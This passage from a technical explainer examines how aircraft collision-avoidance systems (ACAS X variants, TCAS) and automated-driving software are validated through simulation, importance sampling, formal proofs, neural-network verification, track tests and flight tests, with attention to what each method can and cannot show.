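On the three sets of encounters mentioned earlier, ACAS Xa had an NMAC probability 17 to 54 percent lower than TCAS. The set of nearly six million encounters contained roughly one thousand NMACs, which gives a relative error of 3 percent, so in a set of this size even a 17 percent reduction would be well beyond what chance would explain.

Stroeve and colleagues also describe an independent evaluation of earlier prototypes that simulated between about 100,000 and a million encounters. If the NMAC probability were about 1.7 in 10,000, as in the larger set, 100,000 encounters would contain about 17 NMACs, and the relative error would be 24 percent. Testers can compare two systems more precisely with a small set by running both on the same encounters and counting those in which only one fails, because encounters in which both fail don't affect the difference between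 their failure rates.

These error figures cover only the random variation in which encounters were sampled. They do not include errors from mistakes in the encounter model, the simulated sensors or the simulated pilots, and running more encounters does not reduce those errors. Stroeve and colleagues note that the official validation of ACAS Xa used many sets of encounters, but its report gives little information about the models of sensor noise and pilots.

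### When sensors and pilots vary

Engineers usually validate a collision avoidance system by simulating each encounter once, without random errors, and allowing for altimeter errors afterwards. To do this, they add a random error to the vertical distance at which the simulated aircraft passed. If two aircraft passed 150 feet apart, for example, some possible errors would bring them within 100 feet, and the encounter would count as a partial NMAC.

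*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) compared this method with an agent-based simulation, in which each aircraft, sensor and pilot is a separate model that interacts with the others. The simulation runs each encounter many times with different errors. The errors occur during the encounter, so a wrong altitude can change the advisory, which can change how the pilots fly, and their manoeuvres can lead to further advisories.

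An encounter in Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* shows how sensor errors can change the outcome. Two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending, and only one pilot follows advisories. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first advises that pilot to maintain the descent, then reverses to a climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. With sensor errors, ACAS Xa sometimes advises the pilot to descend faster instead, and the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

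The usual method would miss this. The combined altimeter error of two aircraft has a standard deviation of 76 feet, so it would take an error of nearly 17 standard deviations to turn a separation of 1,376 feet into an NMAC. In straight-line encounters that produced at least one NMAC, the simulated separations fell into two groups instead of following a bell curve around one value. One group was below 200 feet, and the other was around 1,300 feet for ACAS Xa or 1,000 feet for TCAS.

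Stroeve simulated four sets of 50,000 encounters. The table shows how much the estimated NMAC probability rose when altimeter errors occurred during the simulation instead of being added afterwards.

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The percentage increases are larger for ACAS Xa, but it started from a considerably lower risk in the three sets where the aircraft turned or changed vertical speed, so the larger increases do not make it the more dangerous system. For example, if ACAS Xa had 50 NMACs where TCAS had 100, a 63 percent increase would bring ACAS Xa to about 82, and a 5.6 percent increase would bring TCAS to about 106. The larger increases do suggest that conventional comparisons may have overstated the advantage of ACAS Xa.

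Stroeve suggests that developers tuned ACAS Xa in simulations that added altimeter errors afterwards, which could have made it less robust to errors that occur in flight. This is plausible because the developers repeatedly adjusted the costs in response to simulation results. Stroeve did not test the explanation, which would require tuning a new version with sensor errors in the simulation and checking whether the gap closed. Whatever the cause, Stroeve's advice to use different models for approving a system than for designing it is sound, because a weakness that comes from a simulation's simplifications cannot show up in that simulation.

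Stroeve used three pilot models with random delays and accelerations. The pilot always obeys in one, decides once whether to obey in another, and decides separately for each advisory in the third. Pilot behaviour typically contributed most to the remaining risk, followed by the type of encounter and then sensor errors. The risk from pilots who did not respond was much larger than the difference in risk between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

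A pilot who responds slowly to an advisory can create more danger than one who ignores it. In one simulated encounter between two descending, turning aircraft with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded as the standard assumes, and 450 feet apart when one of them ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded slowly, a reversal arrived just as the pilot began to obey the first advisory, and an NMAC occurred. Estimates of collision risk usually account for unresponsive pilots by combining simulations in which both pilots respond normally with simulations in which one does nothing, so they leave out slow responses.

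These results do not give a collision rate for real airspace. Every encounter in Stroeve's sets would have ended in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system, so the sets cannot show how often a system turns a safe pass into an NMAC. The sets also do not reflect how common each type of encounter is.

### Simulated traffic for automated vehicles

Estimating an automated vehicle's crash rate in simulation requires traffic in which other drivers make mistakes about as often as real ones do. Liu and colleagues call this a naturalistic driving environment. The simulator samples the other vehicles' actions from probability distributions based on recorded human driving. At each time step, every simulated driver also has a small chance of overlooking one of their six nearest neighbours for a while, which can lead them to cut in dangerously or run a red light.

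Liu and colleagues adjust the probability of each kind of mistake until the simulated crashes match crash statistics. After the adjustment, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This shows that the adjustment worked, but it is weak evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically, because crash statistics guided the adjustment.

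Zhou and colleagues object that any crash rate obtained this way depends on complete and accurate data about human driving, which are hard to collect for every situation. They propose measuring the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous, regardless of how likely each one is. They argue that this share ranks very safe vehicles in about the same order as the crash rate does. But the share depends on which scenarios the tester includes. If a tester doubles the range of starting distances by adding only harmless ones, the dangerous share falls by half, although the vehicle is no safer. The measure may help to rank vehicles, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how many crashes to expect.

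### Making dangerous moments more common

Crashes in realistic traffic are too rare for direct Monte Carlo, so Liu and colleagues apply importance sampling in what they call a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. At each time step, for every action a nearby vehicle could take, the program multiplies the probability that a human driver would take it by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash with the vehicle under test. It then sums these products for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the program makes the challenger's dangerous actions more likely. All other vehicles keep driving normally.

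Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in with a probability of 0.001, and the estimated chance of a crash after a cut-in is 0.2. The numbers below are for a program that mixes 90 percent normal driving with 10 percent dangerous actions.

| | Stay in lane | Cut in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in normal traffic | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Estimated chance of a crash | 0 | 0.2 |
| Probability in the test | 0.899 | 0.101 |
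| Weight | 1.11 | 0.0099 |

The cut-in now happens about 100 times as often, and a crash that follows it counts as about a hundredth of a crash. The program multiplies together the weights from the whole trip. If it altered the probabilities at 50 steps and the driver stayed in lane each time, the weight would grow to 194. To avoid this, the program changes the probabilities only when a crash seems possible.

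The program estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the software under test. If the software has a fault that a human driver would not have, the program may not rate the situation as dangerous and so will not make it more common in the simulation. The mixture keeps every normal action possible, so the fault can still appear, but perhaps too rarely to show up in a few thousand trips.

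Feng, Liu and others introduced this method in 2021. In 2023 they published a version in *Nature* that uses reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that training the surrounding vehicles to challenge the tested one speeds up testing by orders of magnitude. Their own framework, however, uses the 2021 method.

### The crash rate of an open-source driving system

The October 2026 framework has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test checks specific skills, such as responding to a cut-in, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in continuous traffic. Liu and colleagues applied both to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test site. The route includes traffic-light junctions, roundabouts and a main road, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

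The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or one crash every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. This estimate came from about 3,500 trips around the route, each of which ended early if the vehicle crashed. The software received the true positions of other road users, so perception errors could not have caused any of these crashes. The rate therefore reflects prediction, planning and control, and could well be higher with real sensors.

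The human figure may be too low for a fair comparison, because the test counted impacts at less than 5 miles per hour, which drivers often do not report. Correcting for under-reporting could make the ratio several times smaller, but under-reporting is unlikely to explain a factor of 1,000. Liu and colleagues had already published an account of the test in May 2025, so the result may not describe the version of Autoware that developers use now.

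Autoware crashed so often that the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a safe vehicle. Direct Monte Carlo would have needed only about 33,000 simulated miles to estimate Autoware's crash rate to within 10 percent. It would need 33 million miles for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, and that is the case in which importance sampling would have to be shown to be useful. It would take about a million crash-free miles to show that a vehicle crashes less often than a human driver, and many more to show this for fatal crashes alone, because they are far rarer.

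The competency test gives very different numbers for the same software. Autoware passed in 6 of the 14 skills. When another vehicle turned left across its path, 56 percent of the 99 test cases ended in a collision. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose more cases that required hard braking, so this percentage is not a crash rate. They also say that if a vehicle passes every case for a skill, it has that skill with 95 percent confidence. That figure depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, which may not hold for software that fails only under very specific conditions.

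The Driving Intelligence Test found such a failure. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path, then stopped and could not continue. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped on a green light because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. In roundabouts, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers who failed to give way, which led to several crashes. If no other vehicle hits the stopped car, the first two problems do not appear in the crash rate, so a tester who looked only at the rate could miss them.

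## Mathematical proof and exhaustive checking

No matter how many simulated runs finish without a collision, another run could still end in one. A mathematical proof can rule out collisions in every possible run, as long as its assumptions hold.

In the barrier example, if every position error is smaller than 1 metre, the three errors add up to less than 3 metres and the car never hits the barrier. This proof is complete and needs no simulation. But if the errors follow the normal distribution used earlier, all three stay below 1 metre in only about 60 percent of runs, so the proof does not cover the rest.

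### Proving an advisory safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the ACAS X developers to establish when the system's advisories are safe. Because the precomputed table from which ACAS X chooses its advisories was too large to verify directly, they worked out, for each advisory, a "safe region" of positions and speeds from which following it always prevents a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They proved these regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and then compared them with the table.

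The proof assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant horizontal and vertical speed. It also assumes that the aircraft with ACAS X keeps its horizontal course and speed, and that the system knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly. Finally, it assumes that the pilot starts to obey the system within a stated delay and accelerates at a quarter of *g* or more.

The proof works by considering the weakest response that still counts as obeying. Suppose the advisory is to climb at a vertical speed of at least *u*, the aircraft's present vertical speed is *v*, and the pilot reacts at once with acceleration *a*. After *t* seconds the aircraft has gained at least

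*vt* + ½*at*² while it is still accelerating, and

*ut* − (*u* − *v*)² / (2*a*) once it has reached *u*.

A pilot who climbs harder ends up higher, so the aircraft is always on or above this curve. An NMAC can't occur if the intruder stays more than 100 feet below the curve whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and a level intruder 4,000 feet ahead is closing at 200 feet per second. They come within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds, by which time the first aircraft has climbed at least 399 feet. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is less than 299 feet above the first aircraft's starting height.

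The full proof also covers a delayed response, even if the pilot climbs or descends in the worst possible way during the delay. The assumption that the intruder flies straight is harder to justify. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) call it rigid and extend the proofs to intruders that manoeuvre, treating the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

### Comparing the safe regions with the table

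Jeannin and colleagues checked the advisory in each of the table's 648.6 billion entries. They counted an entry as a counterexample if its advisory fell outside the safe region and another advisory would have been safe. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3 percent of the entries, about 15 billion, were counterexamples. The other 97.7 percent include states from which no advisory could be proved safe.

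The table's entries are not distributed according to how often aircraft fly in those states, so neither percentage is a probability of failure. In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 10,000 feet per minute while closing on the intruder at nearly 1,400 knots.

Many counterexamples were also harmless because ACAS X can start with a mild advisory and strengthen it later, whereas the first proof assumed that the pilot would follow the same advisory forever. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore proved that a later advisory can still prevent the NMAC in a second set of regions. This reduced the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

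In one of the remaining counterexamples, both aircraft are descending at the start. The first descends at 2,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 300 feet above it, descends at 3,000. ACAS X tells the first pilot to maintain the descent. Even its strongest descend advisory calls for only 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder still catches up. An immediate instruction to climb would have avoided the NMAC.

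The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores but did not prove the table safe. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between entries, so the best advisory at a point between several entries may not be the best at any of them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. They proved only that the regions are safe under the stated assumptions.

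### A "do not climb" advisory that causes an NMAC

In another counterexample from the 2016 paper, two aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The first is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute (33 feet per second). The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). ACAS X tells the first pilot not to climb.

The table below follows both aircraft, with heights measured from the first aircraft's starting altitude. It assumes the pilot reacts immediately and stops climbing with a downward acceleration of a quarter of *g*.

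| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder's height | First aircraft, no advisory | First aircraft, obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 ft | 600 ft | 0 ft | 0 ft |
| 4.1 s | 3,180 ft | 498 ft | 135 ft | 68 ft |
| 17.5 s | 500 ft | 163 ft | 578 ft | 68 ft |
| 20 s | 0 ft | 100 ft | 660 ft | 68 ft |

Without the advisory, the aircraft are at the same altitude after about ten seconds, while still 1,900 feet apart horizontally, and the first aircraft passes 560 feet above the intruder. If the pilot obeys the advisory, the first aircraft levels off and the intruder descends to within 32 feet of its height as they meet. With a five-second delay, the first aircraft would level off at 233 feet, still only 70 feet above the intruder when they come within 500 feet of each other.

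ACAS X could still prevent the NMAC by changing the advisory in time. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues had traced a similar counterexample mainly to inaccurate estimates of the time until the aircraft meet, and the developers were improving that part of the system. The developers had independently found the behaviour in the table above through simulation and were correcting it in a later version.

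### Checking neural networks that replace the table

ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, issues turn advisories. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate an early version of it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. It uses the distance between the aircraft, their angles and their speeds to score five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

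*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each of a network's 300 internal nodes computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. Specifying which nodes pass on zero would reduce the whole network to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to try one by one.

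A small network shows how splitting into cases works. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two nodes that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and an output equal to their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, the program looks for an input that makes it larger:

- If the first node is positive, *x* is between 0 and 1. The second node must then be zero, and the output is *x*, which is at most 1.
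- If the first node is zero, *x* is between −1 and 0. The output is −*x*, which is again at most 1.

Neither case contains a violation, so the statement holds for every input. Splitting one node also settled the other. Reluplex uses this effect on a large scale. It first tries to find a solution without splitting, and splits a node only after repairing its value five times. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest.

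Guy Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
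| The same for an intruder straight ahead that is moving away more slowly | 42 | Held on all |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", it advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
| Four further checks of the advice in particular regions | 1 each | Held |

They judged the 35 failures acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The proofs also have a small gap, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic and can't rule out rounding errors that affect a result.

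### From a single output to a whole encounter

Even a property that holds may have little to do with avoiding collisions. The third property in the table applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. The network consistently warns in these conditions, but much too late. The aircraft come within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, and a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 12 feet in that time.

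A failure can be equally uninformative. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that the same property fails on two of the three networks that Guy Katz and colleagues had left out. Those two networks apply when the aircraft are 60 or 80 seconds from losing vertical separation. By then they will have passed each other, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

To rule out collisions, a proof has to cover the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the flight path and the new path affects the next advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for two simplified systems inspired by ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. They used verification tools to bound what the networks could advise, then computed every way the encounter could develop within set limits on how the aircraft move. No near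 midair collision (NMAC) was reachable, so the networks were safe within those limits. They assumed that the intruder flew level in the vertical system and that both aircraft had fixed speeds in the horizontal one. When they loosened the limits on acceleration and turning, they could no longer guarantee safety.

The ACAS Xu prototype networks themselves did worse. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from all possible NMACs and worked backwards one second at a time. They rounded positions, angles and speeds to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs, and ran the networks on those inputs to find which earlier states could lead to an NMAC. They favoured the system by assuming that the intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect and the drone responded instantly, but they still found encounters that ended in collisions,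 even when the networks received the exact, unrounded values.

Bak and Tran did prove a version of the system safe under tighter limits on the drone's speed, but only one that rounds its inputs. Some simplified or restricted systems therefore have networks verified to prevent collisions in the closed loop, but the original prototype fails. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends verification to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, but still cites the ACAS Xu properties as evidence that it could work on real systems. Those properties concern single outputs, so they are no evidence that a network prevents collisions over a whole encounter.

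### Why driving software is harder to verify

The best-known proof for driving shows that there would be no collisions if every road user obeyed the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Applying this result to a particular vehicle also requires proof that its software obeys the rules and that its measurements are accurate enough.

Reluplex needs the weights of the network it checks, so it can't be used on a planner that testers can only run, such as the commercial truck planner. Bak and Tran's method only needs to run the software, but it is impractical with many inputs. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations. A planner that receives four numbers for each of five nearby vehicles has 20 inputs, which at 100 possible values each give 10⁴⁰ combinations, not counting the planner's memory of earlier moments.

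Camera images add a more basic difficulty because nobody has a formula for every image that contains a pedestrian. By contrast, an engineer can write "the intruder is within 1,800 feet" as an inequality. Reluplex can prove that small changes to a particular input do not alter a network's output, but for a camera, such a proof would cover slight variations of one photograph and not a pedestrian in different clothes or light.

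Verifying a simple checker may be more practical than verifying the whole planner. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proposed a separate component for ACAS X that would compare each advisory with the safe regions and replace it if necessary. A similar checker could override a car's sealed planner, but its guarantee would still depend on the perception software reporting other vehicles correctly.

### Proof and search on ACAS X

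The safe-region check and adaptive stress testing (AST) both found failures in which an advisory disrupted an encounter that would otherwise have been safe. In the "do not climb" example, the aircraft would have crossed in altitude safely, but the advisory stopped the crossing. The level-off advisory that Lee and colleagues found with AST caused an NMAC between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. The two groups tested different prototypes, so their results do not show whether either method would have found the other's exact failure.

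Most of the other failures AST found involved unexpected manoeuvres or a third aircraft, which the proof did not cover. Jeannin and colleagues assumed a single intruder flying straight without a collision avoidance system, and they checked only the table, not the parts of ACAS X that coordinate advisories between aircraft. Lee and colleagues ran the complete prototype, so each NMAC they found was a failure of the whole system in their simulator.

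AST examined far fewer situations and could not establish whether the encounters in which it found no NMAC were safe. The proof shows that any state inside a safe region is safe for every way the pilot might obey. However, it does not show how likely a counterexample is, whereas AST searches for the more likely failures.

The developers could use the two approaches together. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of their counterexamples into simulated encounters and ran them on the full system. ACAS X resolved many of these encounters with later advisories, which led the researchers to work out the second set of safe regions.

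## Track tests, flight tests and the accuracy of simulators

Searches and proofs both depend on a model of the world, and the model can be wrong in two ways. A simulator can produce a collision that would not happen in reality, perhaps because the simulated vehicle's brakes are too weak. It can also miss a real collision because it leaves out the cause, such as low sun shining into a camera.

Testers can expose a spurious collision by repeating the scenario with a real vehicle. Missed collisions are harder to find because they are among the cases that passed in simulation, which usually far outnumber the failures. They are also more dangerous, because they can happen to the public after deployment, while a spurious collision wastes engineers' time and may make the software needlessly cautious.

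### Repeating simulated cases on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulation and then in a real car at a test site in California. In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The team simulated 1,294 variations in a detailed digital copy of the site, and about 2 percent were unsafe.

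"Unsafe" meant that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, whether or not the car made contact. At that distance, the pedestrian's centre is 0.4 metres from the front bumper if the car is heading straight for them, but more than 1.5 metres from the car if they are beside it.

Fremont and colleagues chose seven of the variations and ran them 23 times on the track, with a motorised platform pulling a dummy across the road.

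| Result in simulation | Variations | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe variations | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation helped predict which runs would be unsafe. Five of the eight runs it predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, compared with one of the other 15. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a hundred times. With only eight such predictions, though, the true share that are correct could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. Only one run ended in contact, so the study is weak evidence of how often a simulated collision would recur in a physical test.

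The evidence on missed failures is weaker still. In the one unsafe track run that simulation had not predicted, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. About 1,270 variations were safe in simulation, and fifteen track runs are too few to rule out that one in a hundred of them would be unsafe on the track. That rate would mean about 13 missed failures, nearly as many as the 16 or so that simulation would have predicted correctly.

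Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and over five runs of one variation the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy moved in four of the track runs, then simulated each of those runs five more times. Averaged over the whole path, the real car still differed from the simulated ones about four to six times as much as the simulated ones differed from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope.

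The recordings also suggested why the car behaved unsafely. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched back and forth between yielding and going ahead. A simulator that gives the software the exact positions of objects could reproduce the switching, but not the failure to detect the dummy.

Track tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. Simulated traffic can make such tests safer and more varied. For a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Liu and others drove a real automated vehicle on test tracks among simulated vehicles. The second part of Liu and colleagues' 2026 study also includes field tests.

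Driving a real car among simulated vehicles can test whether the simulator models the car's steering, braking and computing delays accurately. But if a computer sends the simulated vehicles' positions directly to the planner, the car's cameras and lidar don't have to detect them, so the test would miss a collision like the one on Fremont and colleagues' track.

### One test in two simulators

Testers can compare simulators with each other much more cheaply than with track or flight tests. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system kept the car in its lane in one simulator but let it leave the lane in the other two.

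When a search used a single simulator, an average of only 47 percent of the failures it found also occurred in the other simulators. When the search ran every test in two simulators and favoured tests that failed in both, the share rose to 70 percent. The failures were lane departures rather than collisions, but a search for collisions could have the same problem.

A failure that occurs in only one simulator may be spurious, but it may also be real and occur only in the most accurate simulator. A search that favours agreement between simulators would then discard a real failure. Two simulators can also agree because they share a simplification, so agreement does not prove that a failure would happen on a road.

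*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple simulators with detailed ones by testing Autoware Mini (a smaller version of Autoware) and the motion planner FrenetiX. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles and used a basic equation for the car's motion, while the detailed one simulated lidar and used more realistic physics. Failures included passing too close to another road user and, for FrenetiX, not reaching the goal.

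Across 592 scenarios, each run in both kinds of simulator, the verdicts agreed 78.5 percent of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. Because most scenarios were safe, much of this agreement could arise by chance. Two simulators that each passed 90 percent of scenarios at random would agree 82 percent of the time.

The study's other error rates imply that its simulators would have agreed about 78 percent of the time for one system and 67 percent for the other if their results were unrelated. Their actual agreement was no better than chance. Both simulators recorded a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios. A pass or failure in the simple simulator was therefore almost no help in predicting the result in the detailed one.

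This design can reveal both missed and spurious failures if the detailed simulator is accurate. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues state that the simple simulators missed failures more often than they produced spurious ones, but the error rates in a footnote imply the reverse, so it is unclear which error was more common in the study.

They still found a use for the simple simulators. They trained a program to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators would agree, and ran the scenario in the detailed one only when the program predicted that they might disagree. In the same computing time, this method found an average of 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone. But when they took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 percent of the emergency-braking tests and 16 percent of the FrenetiX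 tests failed. A tester therefore could not rely on those passes to claim that a system is safe.

### Different results from the same simulator

Some tests, which software engineers call flaky, pass once and fail the next time in the same simulator. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of the driving scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, partly because of bugs and the software that draws the images. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found flakiness in only 1 to 5 percent of tests, depending on the definition of failure. The studies used different tests, so these figures do not show that flakiness has become more common.

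If a flaky collision occurs in 30 percent of repeats, a single run misses it 70 percent of the time, while five runs all miss it 17 percent of the time. But five repeats of a CARLA scenario from *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) would take more than an hour, because each run took about 13 minutes. The same paper reports that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed, so a tester may not know whether two runs contained the same traffic.

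Flakiness is a particular problem for the tree search described earlier, which replays a list of random seeds to return to a promising state. If the replay differs, the search continues from a different state, and any collision it finds may not be reproducible.

A collision that occurs in only some repeats may still be a genuine failure, because the software under test may behave differently from run to run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that uses a randomised search to assign lifts, so its decisions can change between runs even in a deterministic simulator. Fremont and colleagues' simulator was also deterministic, so the variation between their repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Repeating a test shows how stable its result is, but checking whether the result is right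 requires a comparison with a real vehicle.

### Why outcomes differ

A small inaccuracy in a simulator can change the result of an encounter that is close to a collision, and searches are designed to find such encounters. In the earlier example, a car cuts in 14 metres ahead of a truck travelling 8 m/s faster, and the truck just avoids a collision. The table shows how four kinds of inaccuracy could change that result.

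| Cause | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The truck brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.5 s | 2 m to spare |
| Timing | Braking starts 0.3 s later | Contact at 1.8 m/s |
| Sensor rendering | The software recognises the car 0.5 s later | Contact at 4 m/s |
| Physics | The truck can brake at only 3 m/s² | Contact at 2 m/s |
| Road users | Braking starts 0.3 s later, but the car accelerates at 1 m/s² | 2.7 m to spare |

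Timing errors arise because the simulator and the driving software often run as separate programs that exchange messages. If the computer is busy, a message may arrive late. Fremont and colleagues also ran Apollo on different hardware in the car and in simulation, which could have changed its reaction time.

Errors in sensor rendering can cause spurious collisions in simulation or hide ones that would happen on the road. Fremont and colleagues' simulated lidar may have produced fewer points than the real one, which would make a pedestrian harder to detect. A simulated camera with no dirt or glare could make detection too easy.

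Simulated road users may behave in ways that people would not. Naziri and Stocco altered how nearby vehicles steered and called the results realistic by design because they stayed within CARLA's limits. But a real driver might never steer in some of the ways CARLA allows. Naziri and Stocco also found that CARLA can place sensors on the road as invisible objects, which other vehicles then hit. Testers who did not exclude these crashes would count too many collisions.

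### Flight tests of ACAS Xa

Aircraft developers cannot repeat a simulated near mid-air collision (NMAC) in flight as car developers can repeat a simulated crash with a dummy. If two crews planned to pass 150 feet apart vertically, just outside the NMAC limit of 100 feet, the altimeter errors described earlier would bring them within 100 feet about one time in four. Test crews therefore have to keep well apart. Katz and colleagues add that cost and scheduling limit how many encounters developers can fly.

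The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major developmental flight tests. They used the data to check and update their simulation tools. They also collected pilots' opinions of the alerts and found several performance problems to fix.

The 279 encounters were far too few to measure how often ACAS Xa fails. In the large simulated set mentioned earlier, a prototype had an NMAC in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one NMAC in the flights would be only about 5 percent, and the scripted encounters were chosen to be safe. The flights could, however, check whether the simulator correctly represented the sensors, the timing of alerts and the pilots' responses. An error in any of these could make the simulator show collisions that would not happen and miss ones that would.

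In a later operational evaluation, line pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, without scripted encounters. The evaluation showed that the developers needed to update the logic for traffic alerts and adjust the trackers, which estimate the position and motion of nearby aircraft. Lee and colleagues' search would probably have missed both problems, because their simulator had no sensor noise and left out the effect of traffic alerts.

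A similar trial of TCAS in the 1980s had found several surveillance problems and led to changes in the system's alerts, including a higher altitude limit for low-level alerting. These trials in normal service could reveal problems that nobody had thought to simulate, but they were unlikely to include a rare collision.

### Real aircraft and simulated traffic

Simulated traffic lets a real aircraft encounter an intruder without risking a collision. In Flight Test 6, NASA flew a real drone among simulated aircraft, some following scripted routes and others controlled by people on the ground. The drone's pilot did not know the encounters in advance. NASA wanted to see whether pilots responded as they had in its earlier simulator studies, so the test could reveal errors in simulated pilot behaviour.

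The same 2019 campaign included scripted encounters. *Detect-and-Avoid*, NASA's analysis of those encounters, found that pilots' decisions and intruders' manoeuvres were leading reasons why avoidance was ineffective. This fits Stroeve's earlier simulations, in which pilot behaviour contributed most to the remaining risk.

In April 2026, Reliable Robotics, a US company that automates aircraft, announced that it had completed flight tests for the FAA with remote pilots and simulated aircraft. The tests evaluated collision avoidance in the airspace around airports (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights*, 2026). FLYING's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* reports that the system behaved differently in en route airspace than near airports, so testers cannot assume that results from one apply to the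 other.

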